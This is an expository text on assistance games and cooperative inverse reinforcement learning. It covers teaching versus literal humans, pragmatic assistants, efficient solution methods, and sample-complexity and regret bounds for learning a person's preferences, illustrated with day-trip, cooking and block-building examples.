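The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, allows for this. Formally, it has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function T(s, a_P, a_A, s′), which now depends on both the person's action a_P and the assistant's action a_A;
- a set Ω of possible reward parameters, and a reward R_ω(s, a_P, a_A) that both players receive;
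- a starting distribution over s and ω, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

The person learns ω before the first move and the assistant doesn't, but both see the state and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected return. Because the players share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, without a separate reward for either activity. If the assistant's actions are suggestions and the state records the latest one, the game also covers advice.

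When two players know different things, planning is usually far harder than in a POMDP, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, however, the only private information is ω, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know ω. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a decision rule for the person, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". The person follows the part that applies to them, and the coordinator updates its belief about ω.

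The hidden state is the pair (s, ω), so there are |S| × |Ω| hidden states. The assistant can therefore play optimally knowing only the current state and its belief about ω. The reduction assumes the players can agree on their rules before the game starts, which a traveller and an assistant who have just met can't do.

### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with an example that even a perfectly rational person may have good reason to act differently. In the example, the person makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth ω and a staple is worth 1 − ω. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over ω between 0 and 1.

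An expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples if ω is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this will make 90 staples if the expert makes two staples, and 50 of each item if the expert makes one of each.

Suppose ω is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, those are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, those are worth only 1, but the assistant's 50 of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. For any ω below 0.5, making one of each is better when 51 exceeds 92(1 − ω), that is, when ω is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the same holds up to about 0.554. The assistant's replies are still the best ones when the person behaves this way, so neither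 player could do better by changing strategy alone.

In simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid, an expert demonstrator typically went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A demonstrator who chose a route for teaching also visited other good areas. The assistant used a standard inference method in both cases, but it learned the reward more accurately and missed out on less reward when it learned from the teaching routes. Teaching worked best when the assistant assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices.

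### Solving the game without listing every rule

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but very many actions. If the person has |A_P| actions, there are |A_P|^|Ω| decision rules, because a rule assigns an action to each possible reward. A cook who can prepare one of three ingredients or wait has 16 rules if there are two possible recipes and more than a million if there are ten. For the day trip, with 100 actions and about a million patterns of interests, the number of rules would have about two million digits.

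Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor. Their method works backwards from the last step and values complete plans for the assistant. A plan σ consists of an action a_A to take now and a further plan v(a_P) for each action the person might take. Its value when the true reward is ω is

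α_σ(s, ω) = R_ω(s) + γ max_{a_P} Σ_s′ T(s, a_P, a_A, s′) α_v(a_P)(s′, ω).

When the computer reaches σ, it has already calculated the values of the later plans. The person knows ω, so the computer can find their best action for each ω separately, and together these actions form the best rule. With ten recipes and four actions, this takes 40 evaluations instead of a search through about a million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is optimal and that each step of the calculation shrinks by a factor of |A_P|^|Ω|.

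In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe version in 0.31 seconds. The new method must still handle the assistant's own plans, whose number grows quickly, so larger systems such as AssistanceZero rely on approximations.

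Replacing the maximum in the equation with an average over softmax choices allows for a person who makes mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already studied such a person in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Because the person's choice depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses, they looked for a rule for choosing and a rule for interpreting that fit each other. In their simulated kitchen with four recipes, the team cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time at β = 5, compared with 46 per cent when the person ignored the assistant's uncertainty and the assistant expected this. At β = 1, the person's choices were too noisy to teach the assistant well, and the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

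Several pairs of rules may fit. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for red works if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but it has no mathematical advantage.

A person can also teach the assistant by waiting. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich needs meat and two slices of bread, and soup needs meat, one slice of bread and two portions of tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which only soup needs, while a person who wants a sandwich waits, because bread would fit either recipe. If the person waits, the assistant can infer that they want a sandwich, since otherwise they would have started on the tomatoes.

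Malik and colleagues also varied the person's behaviour and the assistant's expectations separately, with four recipes. When the person taught, the team succeeded in over 90 per cent of runs on average. When the person ignored the assistant, the team succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs if the person chose perfectly and 40 per cent if they chose noisily. The assistant's expectations often mattered less. When the person taught but sometimes made mistakes, nearly all of the benefit came from the person's behaviour. The team succeeded in 96 per cent of these runs if the assistant expected perfect teaching, and 97 per cent if it expected a perfect cook who wasn't teaching.

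### The limit on a literal reading

A *literal* person acts as if nobody were learning from them, and a *literal* assistant assumes the person is literal. A *teaching* person also considers what their actions will reveal, and a *pragmatic* assistant assumes the person is teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a small building task to show how badly a literal assistant can get stuck. A person and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the person knows which. The first two blocks, one on top of the other, belong to both shapes. The person then places a block, and the assistant places the last one. One shape, which we can call the low shape, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

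Let b be the assistant's starting probability for the low shape. A literal person who never makes mistakes always builds at the side if they want the low shape. If they want the L, either move is equally good, so they build at the side half the time. When the assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the low shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

| Starting probability of the low shape | After a block at the side | Where the literal assistant builds |
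|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | On top |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | On top |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | At the side |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | At the side |

The probability passes one half only if b is above one third. Below that, a person who wants the low shape ends up with an L wherever they build. If they build at the side, the assistant still thinks the L is more likely and builds on top. If they build on top, the assistant is certain that they want the L and builds at the side. Assuming that the person is more rational can't change this, because the formula already assumes they never make mistakes.

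The same limit applies with more goals. If the person takes an action that is among the best for several goals, the assistant weighs each of these goals by its starting probability divided by the number of actions that are tied as best for it. The assistant can't become certain of any of these goals, however rational the person is.

### Reading the same move as a signal

The limit exists because a literal person who wants the L has no reason to prefer one move to the other, whereas someone who thinks ahead to the assistant's reply does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore imagine a teaching person who expects a literal assistant, and then design a pragmatic assistant that expects the person to teach in this way.

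Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal assistant chooses by a softmax rule with β = 1. After a block at the side, it gives the low shape a probability of one third and builds at the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it is certain of the L and builds at the side with probability 0.88. The table shows the person's expected points from the last two blocks.

| Person wants | If they build at the side | If they build on top |
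|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who is teaching and chooses perfectly will place a block at the side if they want the low shape and on top if they want the L. When the pragmatic assistant sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that the person wants the low shape and completes that shape. This works as long as the assistant initially gave the low shape a probability above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the assistant corrigible, meaning that the person can always correct its belief.

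The signal depends on the imagined literal assistant being a little unreliable. If it always took its best action, a person who wants the L would earn 2 points with either move and one who wants the low shape would earn 0 with either, so neither would have a reason to prefer one move over the other. Noise makes building on top the safer way to get an L. The person has to respond to the difference in expected points between the moves, which shrinks rapidly as the noise does. In the example with b = 0.2, if the teaching person chooses by a softmax rule with β = 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic assistant's probability for the low shape to 0.71. With a noisier person (β = 1), the probability rises only to 0.31 and the assistant would still build an L.

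This single round of reasoning gives the best possible result in games that are "action-separable", meaning that no action is a best teaching action for more than one goal. After any of these teaching actions, the players must also still be able to earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The building task meets both conditions. Two blocks at the side earn the full 2 points for the low shape, and one on top followed by one at the side earns the full 2 for the L.

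Since no teaching action belongs to two goals, the person's move identifies the goal. The assistant then acts as it would have if it had known the goal from the start. Because teaching doesn't reduce the reward, the two players earn as much as fully informed players could. No other pair of policies can earn more, so further reasoning about each other's beliefs can't improve the result. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, since both receive the same reward. Given the value of each pair of moves for each goal, the remaining computation grows in proportion to |Ω| × |A_P| × |A_A|.

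Few realistic problems will meet the condition. It requires at least as many actions as goals, so one change to a day-trip plan can't distinguish between a million patterns of interests. The office-supplies game doesn't meet it either, because it has three actions for infinitely many values of ω and teaching sometimes reduces the reward slightly. In other games, an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying a single one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave those games for later work.

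### When people aren't teaching

People do teach when asked to. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions, and the participants knew which colours were safe. Some played only for points. Others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

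Participants who were teaching went out of their way to step on safe colours, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just playing. Both groups earned about the same number of points from their own routes. A standard inference algorithm that did not account for teaching learned the rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the players' routes.

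In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether the person is teaching. The building task illustrates how much this can matter. The table shows how often the players would build the right shape if one person in five wanted the low shape, the assistant knew that proportion, and nobody made mistakes.

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
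|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching person | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic assistant does badly with literal people because half of those who want an L start at the side, and the assistant takes this as a request for the low shape.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same order holds in every game with a shared reward. A pragmatic assistant is the best partner for a teaching person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal assistant does. By definition, a teaching person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. A literal assistant is the best partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic assistant does. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

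They then tested both kinds of assistant on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with teachers. But the literal assistant did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pragmatic assistant had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

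Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

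A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's routes much better, but using it didn't make the pragmatic assistant any more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting behaviour better need not mean inferring its cause better. Their numerical example can be adapted to sightseeing. Of nine travellers, three love history and six love gardens. Two of the history lovers go to a castle and one to a market, while two of the garden lovers go to the market and four to a garden. An assistant that knows these proportions, but starts out thinking that the two tastes are equally common, will estimate a one-half chance that someone at the market loves gardens. If it wrongly thought that two thirds of garden lovers go to the market, its estimate would be two thirds, which is correct because two of the three travellers at the market love gardens. The error in the person model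 cancels the error in the starting belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives the person more control, however accurate its model is. In the table, the literal assistant succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but it fails everyone who wants the low shape, whatever they do. With the pragmatic assistant, anyone can get either shape if they know how it will interpret their move. This is a good argument for a different standard, and it doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's result about average success, but it depends on people knowing the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations for the building task, where a person gets one move and can't respond to a misunderstanding. Milli and Dragan's data don't include such responses either, because the routes were finished before any assistant interpreted them.

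Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with live responses, in which 12 people cooked with a pragmatic and a literal assistant. The pragmatic assistant was clearly more successful with five recipes, but no better with two to four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which assistant expected teaching, so the study tested only people who knew the convention. Even so, many said they behaved much the same with both assistants.

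Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach instead of making them interpret people more cleverly. The cooking simulations and Ho and colleagues' routes support this, because in both cases a literal assistant benefited from a person's teaching without assuming that the person was teaching.

Outside these small tasks, people may also try to shape what a system learns in ways that neither model covers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people accepted or refused proposed splits of a few dollars. Those who thought they were training an AI system were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the change lasted after the researchers told them the training had ended. These people were demonstrating how they wanted the system to behave,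 which may differ from how they would otherwise have acted. An assistant that saw only the training session would infer that they cared more about fairness than their ordinary choices suggest, and it isn't obvious which behaviour is better evidence of what they value.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people used a music player after reading a short description of how it learned. Those who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour in this way on real platforms. Some ignored songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

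A traveller could do the same by refusing a castle they would enjoy, for fear that the assistant would then fill the day with castles. Literal and pragmatic assistants would probably both count this refusal as evidence that the traveller dislikes castles. But Cen and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour after reading a short description, so an assistant might avoid the problem by explaining what it will conclude from each answer. It might also let the traveller accept one castle and say that one is enough.

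## How much data the learning needs

Someone planning a single day makes at most a few dozen choices, and an assistant with no earlier data about them has to learn from those. Researchers measure how efficiently a method learns in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of observations a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, such as finding advice within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with a benchmark policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

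Besides observing the person, the assistant may have to learn how the environment works, and it needs time to compute. These requirements don't always increase together. De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip assistant was given the map and the ticket prices and saw at most 30 interactions, but it ran 750,000 simulated rounds before each piece of advice. Those rounds have little effect on the traveller apart from the wait, whereas every question uses up some of their patience.

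### What a few dozen replies can reveal

A plan with eight stops is finished after eight changes and a few replies and corrections, so the assistant gets little data from each traveller. It can't make up for this by watching other travellers, because their tastes differ. Watching them can only give it a better starting belief about this one.

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information. The assistant's uncertainty about the day-trip traveller's topic interests is 17.6 bits, so it would need at least 17.6 replies on average to identify every interest, even with ideal questions and perfectly reliable answers. Real replies are less reliable. In the earlier museum example, each type gave the expected reply 88 per cent of the time. A reply that reliable carries at most 0.47 bits, which raises the minimum to about 37 replies.

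The assistant can make a good plan without knowing all of a person's interests. For example, it doesn't need to know whether someone likes naval history if the city's only naval museum is dull and expensive.

### A lower bound and an easier question

Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, in which the assistant watches a person complete a whole task. In a "linear" MDP, the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. The data needed for ordinary reinforcement learning in such an MDP can depend on d and not on the number of states, S. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the data needed to find the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the person's behaviour optimal, still depends on S.

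The proof uses a problem with one decision, which we can picture as a traveller who starts in a random one of S villages and chooses between its museum and a walk. A museum visit is worth ω in every village and a walk is worth 0. The assistant knows all this except the value of ω, which lies between −1 and 1. If the traveller would choose the museum in every village, any ω from 0 to 1 fits. If they would choose the walk in just one village and the museum in the rest, only ω = 0 fits, because both options must then be equally good.

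An assistant that has seen the museum chosen in all villages but one can't tell these cases apart. Its answer can't be close to both feasible sets, so it will be badly wrong in one of the cases. To guarantee an accurate answer, it must observe the traveller in all S villages, even though it is looking for a single number. The same lower bound holds for a person whose choices fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range.

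The difficulty comes from an all-or-nothing test. With a thousand villages and ω = 1, a traveller who takes one needless walk loses only a thousandth of a point on average, but that is enough to exclude ω = 1 from the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far the behaviour falls short under each candidate reward:

C(ω) = J*(ω) − J_person(ω),

where J* is the best expected return under that reward and J_person is the return that the person's behaviour earns. A candidate counts as compatible if C(ω) is below a chosen threshold. One unobserved village now changes the answer by at most a thousandth of a point, so the assistant can work from a sample. If its estimates are accurate to within ε, it can misclassify only candidates whose true shortfall is within ε of the threshold.

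To estimate J_person, the assistant scores each demonstration with the candidate reward and takes the average. If a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and there are K candidates, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

n = (2H² / ε²) ln(4K / δ).

The table applies this to twelve-step days with δ = 0.05, for an assistant that already knows the environment.

| Candidate rewards | Days to get within 1 point | Days to get within 3 points |
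|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,460 | 160 |
| 1,024 | 3,260 | 360 |
| 1,048,576 | 5,250 | 580 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only about 60 per cent to the number of days needed, because K appears inside a logarithm. But even two candidates take 160 days at the coarser accuracy. The assistant in the park-and-museum example was 95 per cent sure after three choices because it assumed that people choose by a softmax rule with a known β, whereas this bound holds for any pattern of choices.

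Compatibility is also a weaker conclusion than it may sound. A reward of zero for everything has a shortfall of zero, so it is always compatible. If someone eats a muffin, a reward that puts cake slightly above the muffin is exactly as compatible as one that puts soup slightly above it.

The other half of the calculation, J*, depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Suppose a traveller always takes the main road and never a certain side street. They are missing something if the side street leads to a lovely square, but not if it leads back to the main road. Lazzati and colleagues proved that when an assistant can't explore, even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough to determine J*. The assistant can then compute only the smallest and largest possible shortfall. For a day trip, a map solves the problem without further observation of the traveller.

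### How quickly the error can fall

Stronger assumptions about the person lead to faster learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly, which produces choices of the softmax kind. Their results assume that:

- the reward is a weighted sum of d known features;
- the assistant knows the environment and the size of the bonus;
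- the demonstrations are independent of each other;
- changing the weights in any direction would change the person's behaviour.

The method looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour closest to optimal. After n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, if errors are weighted by how much they affect behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the learned behaviour falls at the same rate if the person fits the model. Earlier guarantees for this kind of method fell only as 1/√n, so halving the error under them took four times as much data rather than twice as much.

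If the environment is deterministic and the person fits the model, the standard large-sample formula gives a divergence of about d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of demonstrations. With 20 features and 100 demonstrations, the divergence is 0.1, so another day of observation would favour the true behaviour over the learned one by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. This is an excellent match, but it requires 100 days of observation. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, so the formula is unreliable for a handful of demonstrations.

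Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, in a world without chance, no method can improve on this rate in the number of demonstrations, even if it starts with a rough estimate of the weights. When the world involves chance, the constant in their bound can be larger, and it is still unknown whether any practical method uses the data as well as possible. If the person doesn't fit the model, the learned behaviour approaches the best match within the reward family, and more demonstrations don't close the remaining gap.

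Copying the person's behaviour can take as little data as inferring a reward when the behaviour itself follows a simple formula. Inferring a reward needs less data when a simple goal produces complicated behaviour, as seems to happen when someone plans a day around opening hours and ticket prices.

### Learning which advice people follow

An assistant also has to learn how the person responds to advice. In the easier of two settings that Chen and colleagues study, the assistant knows the environment, the reward and what the person does without advice. It doesn't know how likely the person is to accept advice, and this probability may differ for every piece of advice in every state.

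Their algorithm starts by assuming that the person follows all advice. It plans the best advice for such a person, tries it for one episode and updates its estimates. It then plans again using the highest acceptance probabilities that are still plausible given the data. This optimism works because the best achievable result never gets worse when a person accepts more advice, so the plan either does well or produces data showing that an estimate was too high. With high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice is more than ε worse than the best grows no faster than H²S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. The general-purpose bounds that Chen and colleagues cite grow faster with episode length, as H³S²A/ε² or H⁴SA/ε².

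The paper's version of Flappy Bird has 140 states, 3 actions and about 20 steps. With ε = 1, the formula gives 23.5 million games, ignoring constants. This worst-case guarantee allows for 420 separate acceptance probabilities, although the simulated players had only two. An assistant that assumed a single acceptance probability could estimate it to within about 0.18 from 30 pieces of advice, with 95 per cent confidence.

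In the harder setting, the assistant knows nothing in advance about the environment, the reward or the person. The bound then grows as H⁵SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², again leaving out some logarithmic factors. With this much data, the assistant learns near-optimal advice for every possible size of the penalty for giving advice, so the person can decide afterwards how much advice they want. However, this setting assumes that the assistant observes the reward after every step. Neither bound includes the data needed to infer ω from behaviour, which is the day-trip assistant's main task.

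### Learning to understand each other

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an assistance game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person has a preference that only they can see, such as wanting a quiet lunch, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds with one of its own. Both then receive the same reward, and the assistant sees how large it was. The preferences can change in any way between rounds, as long as the changes don't depend on what the players do. Like the pair with the red and blue buttons, the players start without a shared convention, so a large part of what they have to learn is a code.

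The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight. The first rule turns the person's preferences into actions, and the second turns those actions into replies. With ten preferences, ten actions and ten replies, there are 10²⁰ such pairs, too many to compare one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim for 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark's reward and measure regret against that amount.

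The 63 per cent comes from a rounding step in the algorithm. The assistant's rule can be treated as a menu that pairs each action with one reply, from which the person picks the best pair for each preference. Adding a pair helps less when the menu is already good. This property, called submodularity, makes an efficient approximation possible. The algorithm first finds a good menu that may contain fractions of pairs, then rounds it at random to a real one. If any of k pairs would get the person a quiet lunch, and the fractional menu contains 1/k of each, then rounding them independently leaves none of them on the menu with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This rises towards 1/e as k grows, so a suitable pair is kept at least 63 per cent of the time.

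Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, because it would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that seem to need exhaustive search. More rounds wouldn't help, because the obstacle is computation, but in a very small game the players could compare all the pairs.

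When the person and the assistant learn separately, regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The person's algorithm changes its rule about √T times, and after each change the assistant has to find suitable replies again by trial and error. Regret against a benchmark that changes p times grows as √(Tp), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the person can announce each new rule through a short sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to search. Regret then grows as √T, the slowest rate possible up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and 4 times as many with it.

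The bounds also depend on the number of actions. With ten actions on each side, the main term for separate learning is 100 × T^(3/4), which drops below T only after 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think a tighter dependence may be possible. A more basic problem for an adviser is that the person must also follow a learning algorithm, which recalculates a joint plan from all their past preferences. The results also don't cover a long interaction under one fixed preference, such as a day-trip session.

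### Making each observation count

#### A smaller family and a better starting belief

An assistant needs fewer observations if it starts the session with less uncertainty about the traveller's interests. With twenty topics, its uncertainty is 20 bits if each topic has a 50 per cent chance of interesting the traveller, 17.6 bits if the chance is 30 per cent and 9.4 bits if it is 10 per cent. Fern and Tadepalli's bound for their simple assistant limits the expected number of refused offers to the number of bits, provided that people never refuse suitable help. An accurate belief that most people have few interests could therefore halve the limit.

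An assistant's starting belief can favour some policies over others even when it spreads probability evenly over rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Suppose the old town has one sight and the harbour has three, and a traveller can visit only one of the four. If the assistant draws each sight's value from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The assistant therefore starts out 75 per cent sure that the traveller should go to the harbour, just because the designer listed more sights there.

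Lazzati and Metelli instead construct starting beliefs that treat the policies evenly, and derive a formula for the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour. Whether this is better depends on what the designer knows. If the harbour really offers more variety, favouring it seems sensible. With only a few dozen observations, the choice of starting beliefs can easily determine what the assistant suggests.

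#### Asking where the answer matters

The assistant can also choose what to observe. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the assistant picks a starting situation, and a person who chooses by a softmax rule shows what they would do from there. For each possible starting situation, the assistant estimates how much the demonstration would reveal about whether its currently planned action in each state is right, nearly right or clearly wrong. Once it knows that one action is better than another, it doesn't request more demonstrations to learn how much better.

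A cruder method, which asks for a demonstration wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict, can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with three unknown reward parameters and a "jail" that nobody can leave, where every action is equally good. A person in jail acts at random, so their next action is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their reward. The cruder method queried the jail every time and learnt nothing. The method Bajgar and colleagues proposed found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs on this grid.

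They also proved an upper limit on the expected number of queries. Until some policy is reliable enough, there is always a state where watching the person yields at least a certain minimum of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty, which is finite, by that minimum gives the limit. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion queries. On a 10 × 10 grid with the same β, ε and δ, a version of the method that concentrated on the states its plan would visit reached the target after 50 queries. Such guarantees therefore show that the learning will end but can't usefully predict when.

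An older method that places queries where the current plan risks losing most did about as well on another grid, so the choice of query rule may matter little in some problems. Each query an adviser makes also uses up one of the traveller's few replies.

#### Watching in several environments

Watching a traveller in more than one environment, such as the same bay in summer and autumn, can resolve ambiguities that remain in a single one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "repeated" IRL, in which Amin, Jiang and Singh showed that an assistant can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks and sees the person's full policy in each. The paper also describes "environment design", a search for environments where the current estimate of the reward is likely to perform worst.

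Villin and colleagues give the assistant a fixed set of environments. It first collects demonstrations from each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment where it would be most informative. They prove that the worst loss across the set shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of available environments affects only the length of the first phase. An environment outside the set may bring a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

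In one test, a simulated person moved through mazes of 49 squares with three goals of unknown value. The assistant could choose among 100 mazes. When it chose mazes actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as an assistant that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the person couldn't reach any goal. In those mazes the person wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

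In a second test with random environments, active choice did not help when all the environments revealed the same things, and it helped most when they differed unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.13 with active choice, 0.17 with environment design, 0.20 with environments used in turn and 0.24 with a single environment. Active choice also needs much less computation than environment design because it reuses policies it has already calculated.

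All these people were simulated. A real assistant can't move a traveller to another city to see what they do, but it could ask what they would do if it rained or if they had only half the day. Their answers may differ from what they would actually choose.

#### Choices that reveal a trade-off

With a realistic model of how people choose, the assistant can tell which decisions are informative. Suppose a traveller has to book a restaurant table outside or inside, and rain would spoil an outdoor dinner three times as badly as sitting inside would spoil a dry evening. The traveller should book outside whenever the chance of rain is below 25 per cent. The assistant can estimate this trade-off closely from choices made when the forecast is 20 or 30 per cent, but it learns nothing about the trade-off from choices made at 0 or 100 per cent, because everyone would decide the same way.

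*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions of this kind and calculates how many the assistant must observe to learn the trade-off. It shows that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Uncertain decisions also let the assistant identify the exact trade-off of a person who doesn't decide optimally.

The assistant also has to know whether people are judging decisions or outcomes. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with an excellent outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines a model in which people compare two courses of action by the quality of the decisions, and would therefore prefer not buying the ticket. An assistant that expected them to compare outcomes might conclude that they don't care about money. The paper suggests that people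 can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question may influence which they use. The assistant might therefore get fewer confusing replies if it asked "which day went better?" or "which day was better planned?"

#### Doing the computation in advance

Realistic models of people are often slow to evaluate. Without reusing results, De Peuter and Kaski's planner would have needed as many as 750 million search steps for one piece of advice.

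Pre-trained, or "amortised", inference does this work before the session. The designer draws many values of ω and θ, simulates people with those tastes and biases, and trains a neural network to predict their choices directly. During the session, one pass through the network replaces the search. A designer can also train a network to turn a record of choices into a belief about the person. AssistanceZero's network similarly predicted the finished house from the builder's moves.

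This reduces computation, but only indirectly reduces the number of observations needed. In the same waiting time, the assistant can consider more candidates or use a more accurate model of the person, and so learn more from each reply. However, the network can't correct for differences between simulated and real people.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Nearly all these reductions in data come from assumptions that rule out possibilities before the person has done anything. Such assumptions are unavoidable with so little data, and they can be useful even if they are slightly wrong. Suppose a traveller accepts 70 per cent of indoor suggestions and 60 per cent of outdoor ones, and the assistant makes equal numbers of each. One assistant assumes that the acceptance probability is the same for both kinds, and another estimates the two separately. The table shows the typical error in each assistant's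 estimate for outdoor suggestions, and the error calculated for the first assistant as if its assumption were true.

| Suggestions made | Error with one shared probability | Error that this assistant expects | Error with separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After 30 suggestions, the false assumption gives the better estimate, because it lets the assistant learn about outdoor suggestions from indoor ones. After 300, it gives the worse estimate, and from then on the error hardly falls while the assistant's confidence keeps growing. After 3,000, the assistant believes its estimate is about five times as accurate as it is.

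Simple assumptions are therefore often the right choice for a single session with a traveller. They become riskier when an assistant advises the same person for years, or when the mistake is large from the start. If the traveller accepted 90 per cent of indoor suggestions and 40 per cent of outdoor ones, the shared estimate would already be about twice as far off as the separate one after 30 suggestions.

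An assistant can keep the early benefit and limit the later damage by treating such an assumption as a starting belief that data can overturn. It could start with the two probabilities close together and let them move apart as replies come in. It can also check how well its most probable candidate predicts the traveller's next choice. If the predictions are no better than a simple rule such as "accepts about half of all suggestions", the assistant shouldn't be 95 per cent sure of anything about the traveller's tastes. But this check uses the same few dozen replies, so in a single session it will catch only large mistakes.
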